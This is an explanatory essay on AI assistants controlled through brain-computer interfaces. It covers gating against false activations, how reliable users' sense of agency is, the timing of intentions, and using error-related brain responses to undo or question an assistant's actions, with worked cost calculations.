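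The second safeguard, which is for those users, blocks all output until they silently say a keyword. The researchers chose "chittychittybangbang" because it is phonetically complex and rarely comes up. Unlike motor intent, a keyword can mark words as meant for the machine. T12 tried it in real time with 40 sentences, each once with the keyword and once without, and the system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials.

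This is a good result for a first test, but it is weak evidence about false activations. Only the 40 trials without the keyword could produce one. Even if the single error was a missed keyword, 40 trials without a false activation rule out only rates above about 7%, at 95% confidence. The language model also gave the keyword a 50% chance of beginning an utterance, which matched the test but would be far too high at home. If only one utterance in a hundred began with the keyword, a model set to that rate would need neural evidence 99 times as strong to reach even odds. This setting would reduce false activations but cause more missed keywords.

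The keyword also doesn't make the decoding that follows more accurate. Once the system had unlocked, 43% of the words were wrong, even with the 50-word vocabulary. At that rate, if errors were independent, about one in 17 five-word commands would be decoded correctly. The keyword doesn't stop the system from decoding private speech either. The decoder processed everything T12 said silently, and software withheld the text until the keyword appeared.

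### How rare false activations have to be

A detector that is right 99% of the time sounds reliable, but it has to be right all day. Suppose that it checks once every 10 seconds whether the user is giving an instruction. Over 16 waking hours it makes

16 × 3,600 / 10 = 5,760 checks

If 1% of checks raise a false alarm, the assistant starts about 58 times a day without an instruction. If the user also gives 20 real commands that day and the detector catches 98% of them, real commands account for only about a quarter of activations.

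A week contains 40,320 checks. Keeping false activations below one a week therefore requires a false-alarm rate below 1 in 40,320 checks, or about 0.0025%. This is roughly 400 times lower than 1%, and a test with 40 or 80 trials is far too small to establish it. If false alarms occur at a steady rate, a developer would need about three weeks of waking use without a false alarm to be 95% confident of meeting the target.

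Requiring several detections in a row is less effective than it looks, because false alarms tend to cluster. If they were independent, two in a row at 1% each would happen about four times a week, and three in a row about once in 25 weeks. In practice, whatever confuses the detector, such as a podcast, tends to continue for a while. Each added detection also gives the system another chance to miss a real command.

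Not every false activation leads to an action. The agent may receive gibberish and do nothing, or the user may catch the mistake if the system asks for confirmation after decoding. But language models are good at turning noise into plausible sentences, and 58 confirmation requests a day would themselves be a burden.

### What other gates cost

Automatic detection of attempted speech requires the least effort, which is why Neuralink's prototype uses something like it. Its weakness is that the brain's speech areas also respond to other people's voices. In *Don't put words in my mouth*, Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on syllables spoken aloud by five epilepsy patients, then ran them on recordings of the same patients listening to someone else. On average, the decoders misclassified 37% of the heard syllables as the patient's own speech (range 4% to 93%). Decoders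 trained on mimed syllables, which are closer to what a paralysed user produces, misclassified 28%.

Better training greatly reduces false activations. Silva, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex*, worked with two people who had lost their speech through strokes. They added recordings of listening and reading to the training data, and a second model that checked each detected attempt to speak before the system decoded it. Reading and listening then caused no false activations in 63.2 minutes, although one laugh caused one. Without these measures, one participant's system would have started as often as every 27 seconds. The system missed about 4% of one participant's real attempts and 2% of the other's. An hour without false activations is too short to rule out a true rate of up to about 45 a day.

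The check slows the system down. Silva and colleagues estimate that it needs one to two seconds of signal after the user starts speaking. One participant preferred the slower, stricter system everywhere. The other wanted it for formal occasions such as work presentations, but strongly preferred a fast system with some false alarms in informal settings. People can laugh off a stray word among friends, but an agent with access to email seems closer to the formal case.

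Detectors are also harder to build for people who make no sound, because developers can't use a microphone to tell when an attempt to speak began. *Real-time detection of spoken speech from unlabeled ECoG signals*, a pilot study of one participant with ALS, used brain recordings alone to detect when the participant spoke, with a median timing error of about half a second. The researchers could measure this error because the participant could still speak to some extent.

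A button largely avoids the problem of stray brain activity, but it takes effort each time and excludes anyone who can't make a reliable movement. Some people can use their gaze instead. Card and colleagues let Harrell turn his brain-controlled cursor on and off by looking at an on-screen button. His speech decoder runs continuously and detects by itself when he is trying to speak. Looking at a button takes a moment, and it excludes people who can't hold their gaze steady.

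A user can say a wake phrase through attempted speech without working hands or eyes. Saying it takes effort, and at Harrell's 56 words a minute, a four-word phrase takes about four seconds. A shorter phrase would be faster but easier to confuse with ordinary talk. A silent keyword is less tiring, but it may not suit the small percentage of people who, Cohen and Zhang note, report no inner speech.

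The remaining option is a brain switch, a deliberate pattern of brain activity used only to turn the system on. In *Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, Leinders, Aarnoutse and colleagues (2026) developed one for a woman who needed to call her carers at night. By day she clicked by attempting to tap her fingers. Her brain signals changed at night, so when the researchers applied the daytime decoder to nighttime recordings made before she began using the system at night, it registered 245 unintended clicks an hour.

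Her carers taped her eyes shut at night to protect them, so the new switch couldn't rely on a screen. Instead, she followed the rhythm of her ventilator, attempting to move her hand during one four-second breath and resting during the next. After about eleven cycles, roughly a minute and a half, the system let her call a carer. Over 337 nights logged during more than a year of real use, false calls occurred on 8% of nights and missed calls on 15%. That false-call rate would meet a target of less than one false activation a week, at least at night.

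Ninety seconds is tolerable for someone with no other way to call for help, but nobody would want to spend that long before every email. The team tried shortening the sequence from eleven cycles to ten, but there were two false calls the next night. They went back to eleven because she preferred a missed call to a false one.

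## How far a user's sense of agency shows what was intended

No gate is perfect, so it will sometimes be unclear whether the user told the assistant to act. When the man selling his house sees that the acceptance has gone out, the assistant can ask whether he meant to send it. His answer will draw on his sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its effects. People rarely have reason to doubt this feeling about their own hands, but a BCI user can feel that he caused an action when he didn't, or that he didn't when he did.

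### Where the feeling comes from

Psychologists have two main accounts of the sense of agency. In the comparator model, the brain keeps a copy of each command it sends to the muscles and uses the copy to predict what the person will feel and see. If the prediction matches what happens, the person feels that he did it. If the hand moves late or goes the wrong way, the feeling weakens. In the other account, the person compares what happened with what he wanted and, if the two match, infers afterwards that he caused it. Many researchers now combine the accounts and hold that inference counts for more when the prediction is weak.

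If the man's sense of agency comes from comparing a command with its result, his testimony carries some information about the command. If he infers his agency from the result, "I did that" mostly means "that is what I wanted", and he might say it about an email he was glad about, whatever caused it to be sent.

Researchers measure the sense of agency directly by asking people whether they felt it or how strongly. They also measure it indirectly through intentional binding, in which people judge the gap between a movement and its effect to be shorter when the movement is voluntary than when it is involuntary, such as a twitch caused by a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex. In a typical experiment, participants press a key, hear a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimate the gap. Researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

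### A cursor that went the right way for the wrong reason

A BCI lets experimenters separate the command from the result, which is very hard to do with a healthy hand. Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, trained 15 healthy people to move a cursor left or right by imagining they were clasping the left or right hand. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). On each trial an arrow showed which way to move the cursor, and afterwards participants said whether they had felt in control of it.

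With no added delay, they said yes on 84% of trials. Delaying the cursor by 3.75 seconds lowered this to 58%, and reversing its direction lowered it to between 20% and 34%. Delays of up to a second made no measurable difference, although delays of 150 to 300 milliseconds can weaken the sense of agency in studies of ordinary movement. So far, the results fit the comparator model.

Participants' reports of control matched the decoder's output less well when the decoder was wrong. In the first of the two experiments, its output pointed in the cued direction only about 77% of the time. On reversed trials, the cursor moved opposite to the decoder's output, so when the decoder was mostly wrong, the cursor went mostly where the arrow had pointed. Participants then tended to say that they had controlled it. For example, if the arrow points right and the decoder reads "left" for 70% of the trial,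 the reversed cursor moves right for 70% of the trial, and the participant will more likely than not claim a movement opposite to what the system read from his brain. In every condition, participants became as likely to claim control as to deny it once the cursor went the right way for somewhere between 62% and 68% of the time. After allowing for how often the cursor went the right way, Evans and colleagues found that the decoder's accuracy explained only 0.07% of the remaining variation in the answers. Even when the cursor moved at random, participants claimed control on 39% of trials, with wide differences between people.

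A language model that repairs a badly decoded sentence resembles the reversed cursor. If the sentence comes out as the user hoped, he will probably claim it as his own, but his claim won't show how much of it he supplied.

Evans's participants were beginners with a noisy signal, and a practised user with an implant is harder to fool. In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) studied a man paralysed by a neck injury who had used an implant in his motor cortex for two years. When he tried to move his hand or thumb, the system decoded the attempt and stimulated his forearm muscles to produce the movement. On half of the trials, the researchers produced the opposite movement. When he could feel his hand but not see it, he claimed 97.5% of the correct movements and 8.8% of the opposite ones as his own. When the only feedback was a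 virtual hand on a screen, the figures were 93.8% and 5.2%.

The researchers then made the two senses conflict. The man claimed as his own 69% of the movements that felt right but looked wrong, and 52% of those that looked right but felt wrong, so bodily feeling counted for more than sight. Sending an email produces no bodily feeling, so in that respect even a sender as skilled as this man is closer to Evans's participants, who had only a screen to judge from.

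The same recordings suggest a problem with using the implant to check afterwards whether the user intended an action. Before the hand moved, activity in the motor cortex reflected the movement the man intended. In the 600 milliseconds after it began to move, the activity reflected the movement the stimulator had produced more than the one he had attempted. When the two differed, the decoder's support for the movement opposite to his attempt rose. A system that looked for confirmation then could mistake the brain's response to an action for a sign that the user had wanted it. Serino and colleagues found this only when he felt the movement, so it is a greater concern for devices that move the body than for an assistant that sends email.

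Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, used intentional binding to test whether acting through a machine weakens the sense of agency. In their first study, 27 people pressed a key with their own finger and then with a robotic hand that they controlled by imagining a movement. Their average estimates of the gap between the keypress and the tone did not differ between the two hands, but their estimates at the shortest and longest gaps did. At the shortest gap, they estimated 210 milliseconds for their own hand and 290 for the robotic one. At the longest, they estimated 624 for their own hand and 541 for the robotic one. Neither this study nor the second included an involuntary movement for comparison, which, as Caspar and colleagues acknowledge, limits what the results can show about how strong the sense of agency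 was with the robotic hand.

Participants whose brain activity was decoded more accurately reported more control, although nobody told them how accurate the decoder was. The correlation was 0.44 in the first study and 0.30 in the second, which trained 30 new people over two days, so accuracy accounts for about 19% and 9% of the variation in reported control. Users can apparently tell to some extent how well a system works for them in general, but it is less clear that they can tell on a single occasion. From trial to trial in the second study, the correlation between ratings of control and the interval estimates, which are supposed to measure the same feeling, had a magnitude of only about 0.1.

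### Control without a connection

Other experimenters removed the link between brain and machine. Lynn, Berger and colleagues (2010), in *Mind control?*, gave people a fake BCI and asked them to move an object on a screen. Their brain activity could not affect the object, yet they reported moving it deliberately. Bashford and Mehring (2016), in *Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand*, showed people an extra virtual hand that made the correct movement 80% of the time, regardless of their brain activity. Those participants also believed that they controlled it.

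In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025), thirty healthy people learned to close a virtual hand by imagining a squeeze while an EEG system decoded the attempt. In the main experiment, 200 of the 300 trials were fake, and the hand closed about four seconds after a cue regardless of brain activity. Participants rated their sense of agency from 1 to 9, averaging 5.75 in the fake trials and 5.57 in the real ones, which is not a significant difference. When the researchers told them about the fake trials afterwards, all the participants said they had been unaware of them.

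The ratings alone are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers had asked participants to treat 5 as the midpoint and to use the whole scale, which pushes any average towards the middle. No participant noticed the fake control, and that is harder to explain away. Real control of this system was slow and its timing was unpredictable, so fake control with a similar delay felt normal. An AI agent that takes a few seconds to respond and usually does something sensible would give its user about as little basis for telling whether they were really controlling it.

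Bertoni and colleagues mainly asked why the same outcome can feel like one's own on one trial and not on the next. They reanalysed 210 trials in which the paralysed man's hand had felt right but looked wrong, or the reverse. His answers depended partly on a rhythm of about eight cycles a second in his motor cortex. He was more likely to say the movement was his if the rhythm was near a particular point in its cycle about a quarter of a second before his hand moved. The researchers found a similar effect in the 30 EEG participants and in ten other people who lifted a finger. This evidence is correlational, but the man had attempted the requested movement on all 210 trials, and the decoder had recognised it. When the cues conflict, a user's answer about whether a movement was his own may partly reflect the state of his brain at that moment.

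### When the intention occurred

Someone who says "I had already decided against it" is also making a claim about when they decided, which is even harder to check. In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to watch a fast clock, make a small hand movement whenever they felt like it, and report where the clock stood when they first felt the urge. The reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before the movement. A slow change in the brain's electrical activity, called the readiness potential, had begun several hundred milliseconds before the urge. Libet concluded that the brain starts to prepare a movement before the person is aware of deciding to move, though he thought the person could still veto it.

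If Libet was right, a decoder could detect a decision before the user knew of it, but critics doubt that the early signal is a decision. Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed in 2012 that brain activity drifts up and down at random, and that a person with no reason to move at any particular moment moves when the drift crosses a threshold. Recordings aligned to the moment of movement would then show a rise beforehand, even if nothing was decided until the drift crossed the threshold. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* raises another objection, citing experiments suggesting that the readiness potential seen before arbitrary choices is absent before more deliberate ones. Accepting an offer on a house is a deliberate choice, so a decoder tuned to the readiness potential might have little to detect.

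In *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) used an implant to repeat Libet's procedure with the same paralysed man as in Serino's study. Bertoni's implant data come from these two studies, so the implant findings in all three papers rest on one person. The man held a ball and squeezed it whenever he chose, and a tone followed 300 milliseconds later. The researchers could make his hand close when he hadn't intended it, withhold the stimulation that closed it when he had, or leave out the tone. After each trial he used a clock to report the time of the intention, the movement or the tone.

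When he intended to move and his hand moved, he judged that the intention came 71 milliseconds before the movement. When the researchers closed his hand without his intending it, he judged the movement to be about 170 milliseconds later than he did when he had intended it. When he intended to move but his hand stayed still, he judged the intention to be about 200 milliseconds earlier than when his hand moved, even though the system had behaved normally until after he formed it. The conditions ran in separate blocks, so he may have come to expect that his hand wouldn't move. Even so, the result suggests that what follows an intention can change when a person remembers having it.

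On average, firing in his motor cortex began to rise 14 milliseconds after the time he reported for his intention. Noel and colleagues treat this timing as uncertain by about 120 milliseconds either way, because the neural response remained clear when they randomly shifted the reported times by up to that much. The man also reported his movements roughly half a second too early. In a separate analysis, the decoder's average output for intended and unintended movements diverged 1,100 milliseconds before the movement, about half a second before the reported intention. Because this is a difference between averages, it doesn't show that a system could recognise a single intention that early.

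It is also unclear how far this applies to other people. The man had used the implant for more than five years, his brain may have adapted to the injury or the device, and the electrodes covered only one area. Noel and colleagues cite earlier recordings from other patients in which neurons further forward in the brain became active 700 to 1,500 milliseconds before the reported intention. Developers who want earlier signals therefore have a reason to place electrodes outside the motor cortex.

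### What a decoder that acts early takes away

Acting on an early signal makes a device faster, but it can take away the user's chance to change his mind. Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) measured how long that chance lasts in an experiment that their group summarises in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*. Ten people played a game against a computer, winning a point if they pressed a foot button while a light was green and losing a point if they pressed it after the light had turned red. The computer monitored the player's EEG for a readiness potential and tried to turn the light red in time to interrupt the press.

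Players could cancel the movement if the red light came more than about 200 milliseconds before their leg muscles became active. If it came later, they began to move anyway, though they sometimes stopped before pressing the button. *Probing for Intentions* cites an earlier estimate of this limit, about 130 milliseconds, by Matsuhashi and Hallett. Since a readiness potential can start more than a second before a movement, a person can evidently still cancel the movement during most of the potential.

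These figures give a rough estimate of what a fast decoder costs. Let L be the time by which the system acts before the user himself would have begun to move. If L is more than 200 milliseconds, the time he loses for changing his mind is

lost time = L − 200 ms

A system that acts 500 milliseconds early takes away 300 milliseconds. One that could use the earliest difference in Noel's data would take away 900 and act before the user could report any intention. Adding a pause of the same length restores the time but cancels most of the gain in speed. The Berlin group concludes that no critical action should depend on such an early trigger.

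Even the full 200-millisecond limit only measures how quickly people can react to a red light. Reconsidering an email takes seconds, because the user has to read it. With speech, the agent may also act before the user finishes the sentence. At Harrell's 56 words a minute, each word takes about a second. If a user is trying to say "send it tomorrow" and the agent acts as soon as it has "send it", it acts about a second too soon and misses "tomorrow".

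When a decoder acts early, some of its mistakes also go unrecorded. If the user has no time to cancel, the logs contain no canceled actions, and every completed action looks like a correct prediction. In some trials of the duel, the light turned red and the player did not move. The researchers found signs of movement preparation in these trials, so at least some of the players had probably been about to press and then stopped. A system that pressed the button for them would have recorded those trials as successes.

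Nancy Smith's experience suggests what early decoding can feel like. A car crash in 2008 left her paralysed from the neck down, and she later played simple tunes by imagining pressing the keys of an on-screen piano. One of her implants was in the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in planning. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* (2025) reports that the system detected her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously attempted to. She said it felt as if the keys "just automatically hit themselves".

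Smith's brain activity produced the notes, and they were presumably the ones she wanted, but she didn't feel that she was playing them. Both accounts of agency can explain this. A note that sounds before someone tries to play it can't match a prediction based on the attempt, and people don't normally infer that they caused something that happened before they tried. The evidence is only one person's remark, though, and a tune as familiar as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" might feel automatic to any pianist.

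Matt Angle, who runs the BCI company Paradromics, asks in the same article whether people who trade control for speed will find the action disembodied or begin to feel that it was what they wanted all along. Smith felt something like disembodiment. The sham experiments make the other outcome quite plausible, and it is more worrying because users who feel they wanted the action have no reason to complain.

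### What "I didn't mean that" proves

The experiments suggest roughly how much a user's denial of control should count as evidence of an error. Suppose that one action in 20 is the opposite of what the user tried to do. Evans's beginners denied control about four to five times as often when the cursor was reversed as when it was normal and undelayed, so a denial from them would raise the probability of an error from 5% to about 20%. The practised man in Serino's study denied the wrong movement 15 times as often as the right one when he judged by sight, and 36 times as often when he judged by feeling. His denial would raise the probability to about 45% if he judged by sight and 66% if he judged by feeling.

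So a denial is evidence, but errors are rare enough that even an expert's denial can leave the question open. These ratios also come from simple movements that the researchers had asked for seconds earlier, and an opposite movement is easy to notice. The man selling his house can take his time reading the email, which should help him, but he may also regret the sale, which could affect his memory. His denial also doesn't show what went wrong, since he might say the same thing if the decoder got his words wrong, if he was only rehearsing them, or if he meant them and then changed his mind. An error-related potential might help narrow this down, since it doesn't depend on his memory.

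When a user says "I did that", it is good evidence that the outcome suits him, but weaker evidence about how the action came about. It bears more on whether the outcome represents him than on whether he ordered it. Evans's participants claimed authorship only about 2.5 to 4 times as often with a normal cursor as with a reversed one.

The assistant would probably get a better answer by asking the user "What should I do with this draft?" before he sees a result, because he then has to state his intention himself. If it waits until the email has gone and asks "Did you mean to send it?", he can fit his memory to the outcome.

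None of this is a reason for the assistant to argue with him. "I didn't mean that" is a report about the past, but it is usually also an instruction about what to do now, and the instruction holds even if the report is false. Even if he did try to say "send it" and now sincerely but wrongly denies it, he doesn't want the sale to go further, and he is still the principal. The assistant should hold off on further steps, such as writing to his solicitor, and ask whether he wants to send the buyer a correction.

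His denial carries less weight in the record of what happened. If developers label every disowned action as a decoding error, they will train the decoder partly on its user's regrets. The buyer, who may have turned down another house because of the email, needn't accept the denial as proof of an error either. It therefore makes sense to store what the system decoded separately from what the user later said about it.

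The assistant should also be quicker to stop an action when the user denies it was his than to take a new one because he claimed an earlier one. Acting on a mistaken denial usually causes a delay, though the delay could be serious if the action was a call for help. If the assistant treats a mistaken "yes, that was me" as permission to do similar things unasked, it will repeat actions the user never ordered, and he may well keep claiming them.

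## Error responses in the brain as corrections

If the man selling his house sees an acceptance sent against his wishes, his brain produces an error-related potential before he can say anything. Since about 2000, engineers have tried to use this response to correct errors automatically.

Psychologists first described the brain's response to errors in the early 1990s, in people who pressed the wrong key in tests of fast reactions. Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014) review later research in *Errare machinale est*. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a dip in voltage 50 to 100 milliseconds after the wrong press, then a rise further back on the head that varies with the person's awareness of the error. A similar response occurs 200 to 300 milliseconds after people learn that a choice turned out badly, and also when they watch another person or a machine make a mistake. When a BCI misreads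 its user, the response peaks about 200 milliseconds after the user sees the result, dips at about 250 and peaks again at about 320. It seems to come from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region deep between the brain's two halves that helps monitor actions. Many researchers think it reflects a prediction error, the gap between what a person expected and what happened.

Users don't have to learn to produce an error response. *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* describes how a decoder can misread a "backspace" command as easily as any other, and the error response helps with this problem. Without it, a user whose "don't send" was decoded as "do send" would have to stop the email through the same decoder that had just misread the command.

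### Detecting a single response

The peaks and dips are clear in an average over many trials, but a correction system has only one trial, in which other brain activity largely hides the response. Developers therefore train a classifier to tell wrong outcomes from right ones. They show the user a series of outcomes, typically with about one in five deliberately wrong, and record EEG from the top of the head. They then filter out fast fluctuations and train the classifier on the stretch from roughly 200 to 600 milliseconds after each outcome. Chavarriaga and colleagues put the usual accuracy at 70% to 80%. Classifiers tend to recognise correct actions better than errors, partly because the training data contains fewer errors. Once trained, they can work for months.

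The classifier also needs the time when the user saw the outcome. This is easy to get in a speller, where a letter appears on the screen. It is much harder with an email, because the user reads for several seconds and may notice the wrong price at any point. An assistant could show the recipient, the price and the closing line one after another, so that each had its own start time, but this would be slower.

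### Spellers and a robot

A system that has detected an error signal can undo the action, switch to the next most likely one, have the user try again, or ask him. Ferrez and Millán chose to undo the action in a test with a cursor that moved in steps. Their system detected errors with about 80% accuracy, and moving the cursor back reduced wrong steps from about 30% to less than 9% in two people.

Most later work used the P300 speller, which flashes rows and columns of letters and detects a brain response about 300 milliseconds after the user's intended letter flashes. The system displays the letter it has chosen and deletes it if an error signal follows. Spüler, Bensch and colleagues (2012), in *Online use of error-related potentials in healthy users*, tested this with healthy users and people with severe motor disabilities. The six disabled participants, five of whom had ALS, gained 0.37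 bits per selection. Able-bodied people of similar age gained 0.73 bits, and a younger group gained 0.44. For comparison, a perfect choice among 36 symbols conveys about 5.2 bits.

The participants with ALS had error responses much like those of healthy people, which matters because people with ALS are the likely users. People with spinal cord injuries may benefit less. *Differences in Characteristics of Error-Related Potentials* found that their error responses stood out less from the background than those of matched controls.

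Schmidt, Blankertz and Treder (2012) report a larger benefit in *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters*. Their system detected errors with 89.1% accuracy and made eleven participants 49% faster on average, and the least accurate spellers gained most. But automatic deletion did not help one user and slowed the other in *Online Detection of P300 and Error Potentials in a BCI Speller* by Dal Seno, Matteucci and Mainardi (2010).

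Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues (2017), in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, used the error response as the only signal from a person to a robot. A light showed an untrained observer which of two objects was correct, and the observer watched the robot start to reach for one of them. The system recorded 800 milliseconds of EEG, then took another 10 to 30 milliseconds to decide whether the robot should switch to the other object. Twelve people took part, but only five influenced the robot live, and the researchers analysed data from four of those five. Even when the researchers reanalysed whole sessions afterwards, the classifier was right 64% of the time, against 56% for guessing.

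Their more useful finding was that when the system misread the observer and the robot switched from the correct object to the wrong one, his second error response was about twice as large as the first. In recordings, a classifier recognised the second response with 87% accuracy, against 58% for guessing. An assistant that has just undone an action could therefore look for a second response as a sign that the undo was a mistake.

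### When automatic undoing helps

Suppose that an assistant gets 90% of its actions right, and that a detector catches 80% of the errors but also raises a false alarm on 10% of the correct actions. Out of 1,000 actions:

| | Kept | Undone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions | 810 | 90 |
| Wrong actions | 20 | 80 |

Of the 830 actions the assistant keeps, 97.6% are correct, up from 90%. But 90 of the 170 undos, or 53%, cancel something the user wanted.

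Whether this is a good trade depends on what each kind of mistake costs. In a speller, a correct letter moves the user one step forward. A wrong letter sets him back one step, because he has to spend a selection on deleting it, and an automatically deleted letter leaves him where he was. Let p be the share of correct letters, d the share of errors detected and f the false-alarm rate. The average progress per selection is

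without undoing: p − (1 − p)

with undoing: p(1 − f) − (1 − p)(1 − d)

Undoing therefore speeds up the user only if

(1 − p)d > pf

To save time, the detector has to delete more wrong letters than right ones. The one in the example deletes 0.08 wrong letters and 0.09 right ones per selection. The text ends up with fewer errors, but the user makes slightly less progress, 0.79 letters per selection instead of 0.80. With this detector, undoing saves time only if more than one letter in nine is wrong.

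Dal Seno and colleagues published the counts needed to check whether automatic deletion helped their users. One user spelled 109 letters, 74 of them correctly. The system deleted 23 of the wrong letters and 23 of the right ones, so his net progress, counted as right letters minus wrong ones, stayed at 39. For the other user, it deleted 38 wrong letters and 46 right ones, which reduced net progress from 72 letters to 64. The researchers' own measure, which applies similar penalties, put performance with deletion at 1.001 times the original for the first user and 0.873 times for the second.

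If a detector is equally accurate on right and wrong letters, the condition is simply that the detector must be right more often than the speller. This would explain why Schmidt's least accurate spellers gained most. But Chavarriaga and colleagues cite a study of 16 people in which the better spellers gained more, apparently because the system raised fewer false alarms for them.

As decoders improve, undoing their output after an error response becomes harder to justify. Harrell's speech decoder gets about 99% of words right in copying tests. If the detector in the example checked every word, it would delete about 99 correct words for every 8 wrong ones. It would do better checking whole sentences, since about 21% of Harrell's sentences in daily use didn't come out acceptably at the first attempt. Out of 1,000 sentences, it would delete about 168 bad ones and 79 good ones.

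The costs are less even for other actions. If G is the harm avoided by canceling a wrong action and C is the cost of canceling a right one, undoing helps when

(1 − p)dG > pfC

With the example's figures, undoing is worthwhile only if G is more than 1.125 times C. Accepting the wrong offer on a house is far worse than having to repeat "send it", so undoing is worthwhile in that case even if most undos are mistaken. It is not worthwhile for a call for help, because canceling a real call could be much worse than disturbing a carer for nothing.

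An undo also works only if the action is still reversible. The error response comes only after the user has seen the outcome, so the assistant would have to display "sending" and hold the email for a few seconds. During that time, it could also ask the user to confirm. In the example, it would ask about 170 actions in 1,000 instead of all of them, and would still catch 80 of the 100 errors. Asking seems better when either mistake would be serious and the user can answer easily.

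A detector that reports a probability would let the assistant choose between undoing its action and asking the user. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), which uses error responses as a training reward, criticises earlier systems for reducing them to a yes-or-no trigger. Users may also dislike being corrected. Chavarriaga and colleagues mention people whose error responses were easy to detect but who preferred a speller without correction because they saw no benefit.

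### Results from implanted electrodes

Implants give a clearer signal than EEG, and this helps mainly by reducing false alarms. Even-Chen, Stavisky and colleagues (2018), in *Feasibility of Automatic Error Detect-and-Undo System in Human Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, analysed recordings from two people who selected targets and typed with a brain-controlled cursor. They could detect 70% to 85% of wrong selections from activity in the hand area of the motor cortex, while misclassifying at most 3% of correct ones. Even with 70% detected and 3% misclassified, only 28% of undos would cancel a correct action if 10% of actions were wrong. At those rates, automatic undo would speed up typing once about 4% of selections were wrong. Even-Chen and colleagues ran this analysis after the sessions and did not undo any selections live.

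Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, tested a live correction in three people with spinal cord injuries. When their system detects an error, it slows the cursor to 30% of the decoded speed instead of undoing the movement. The user can still see where the cursor is going and steer it back, so a false alarm does little harm.

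The benefit depended on how well the participant could already control the cursor. One man, who had received his implant almost ten years earlier, improved on every measure. Another reached more targets, but not by a straighter path. The third, who already rarely missed a target, gained less. All three found the task easier with the correction on. The detector also worked in a click-and-drag task and in video-game tasks the researchers hadn't trained it for, although they had to recalibrate it every day.

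In recordings from four participants, the activity that the detector picks up began at least 80 milliseconds before the cursor moved away from its target. Gontier and colleagues suggest that the participants could tell the cursor was about to move off target. The recordings also held less information during this period about which way the participant wanted to move the cursor, so the detector may also partly recognise moments when intention is hard to decode. Slowing the cursor makes sense under either explanation, but only under the first would the detected activity reflect a judgement by the user.

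The most relevant result for an assistant that takes spoken requests comes from Hou, Iacobacci and colleagues (2025), who found error signals in the speech motor cortex while people used a brain-to-text system (*Error encoding in human speech motor cortex*). They could recognise the system's mistakes from these signals with up to 86% accuracy. If that accuracy were the same for right and wrong words, automatically deleting the words flagged as errors would save time only when more than 14% of all words were wrong, which is far above Harrell's error rate. The signal might be more useful for choosing which words to check. Hou and colleagues also saw different patterns depending on whether the displayed word differed from the intended one in sound or in meaning. The system could offer the next most likely word after an error in sound, and perhaps go back over the whole request after an error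 in meaning.

### Wrong goal or wrong method

From a plain error signal, an assistant can learn that something may be wrong but not what. In September 2026 KAIST, a South Korean research university, announced Neural Value Alignment, a method intended to narrow this down. KAIST researchers developed it with Microsoft Research Asia and had published it in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in August.

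The method separates two kinds of prediction error. A reward prediction error occurs when the AI has misunderstood what the person ultimately wants. A state prediction error occurs when the AI has the right goal but pursues it in a way the person didn't expect. If the man selling his house wants to phone the buyer and accept the offer, a draft refusing it would cause a reward prediction error, and a draft email accepting it would cause a state prediction error.

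The researchers recorded EEG from people watching an AI perform tasks. They found different patterns for state prediction errors and reward prediction errors, and a third pattern when both occurred together. They then trained a deep-learning system to recognize from EEG alone how the person was interpreting the AI's behavior. In their proposed algorithm, the AI keeps its goal but changes its method after a state prediction error, and looks for a different goal after a reward prediction error.

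In simulations of this algorithm, an AI that used both signals adapted faster when the goal suddenly changed than one that used only one signal or relied on observed behavior. It also adapted faster than existing methods when some of the feedback was missing. The two errors look different in EEG recordings from people, but the evidence that an AI can use this difference to serve someone better comes from simulated interaction. A real user's responses would also change as the user got used to the AI reacting to them.

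KAIST's announcement gives neither the number of participants nor the decoding accuracy, so readers cannot yet work out how many of the corrections would be mistaken. Even a fairly unreliable distinction between goal errors and method errors could help an assistant ask a better question. After a likely goal error, it could ask "Do you want to accept this offer?" After a likely method error, it could ask "Would you rather phone?"

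### Whether an involuntary response can cancel an order

A countermand withdraws an earlier instruction and, like any command, must be addressed to someone. An error-related potential is not a countermand, because the user doesn't produce it on purpose or address it to anyone. The user could agree beforehand that the assistant should hold any email that triggers one, but the authority to hold the email would then come from that agreement.

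Without a stated correction, the assistant has to consider whether something other than an error, such as surprise, could have caused the brain's response. To find out whether the response only reflects how rare errors are, researchers raised the error rate to 40% and 50%. The response still appeared but was smaller, so both the error and the person's expectations matter. A user who has come to expect mistakes from his assistant may therefore react less to them. A user who trusts the assistant may also react to a harmless change, such as a new layout for a letter.

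The user may also dislike an action he still wants. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* cites work by Iwane and colleagues on error responses in people who judged a robot arm's actions by purely personal criteria. The man might wince at the price in the acceptance and still want to accept the offer, because no better one is coming.

The error response may also come from his own mistake. If he looked at "send" when he meant to look at "wait", the assistant did what he selected, but undoing it would still help him. He might even be reacting to his wife dropping a cup as the email goes out, since people respond to other people's errors too.

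He may also have changed his mind after giving the order. This comes closest to a countermand, because he no longer wants the action he asked for. The error response looks much the same in all these situations, so the assistant needs either his words or a lot of context to tell them apart.

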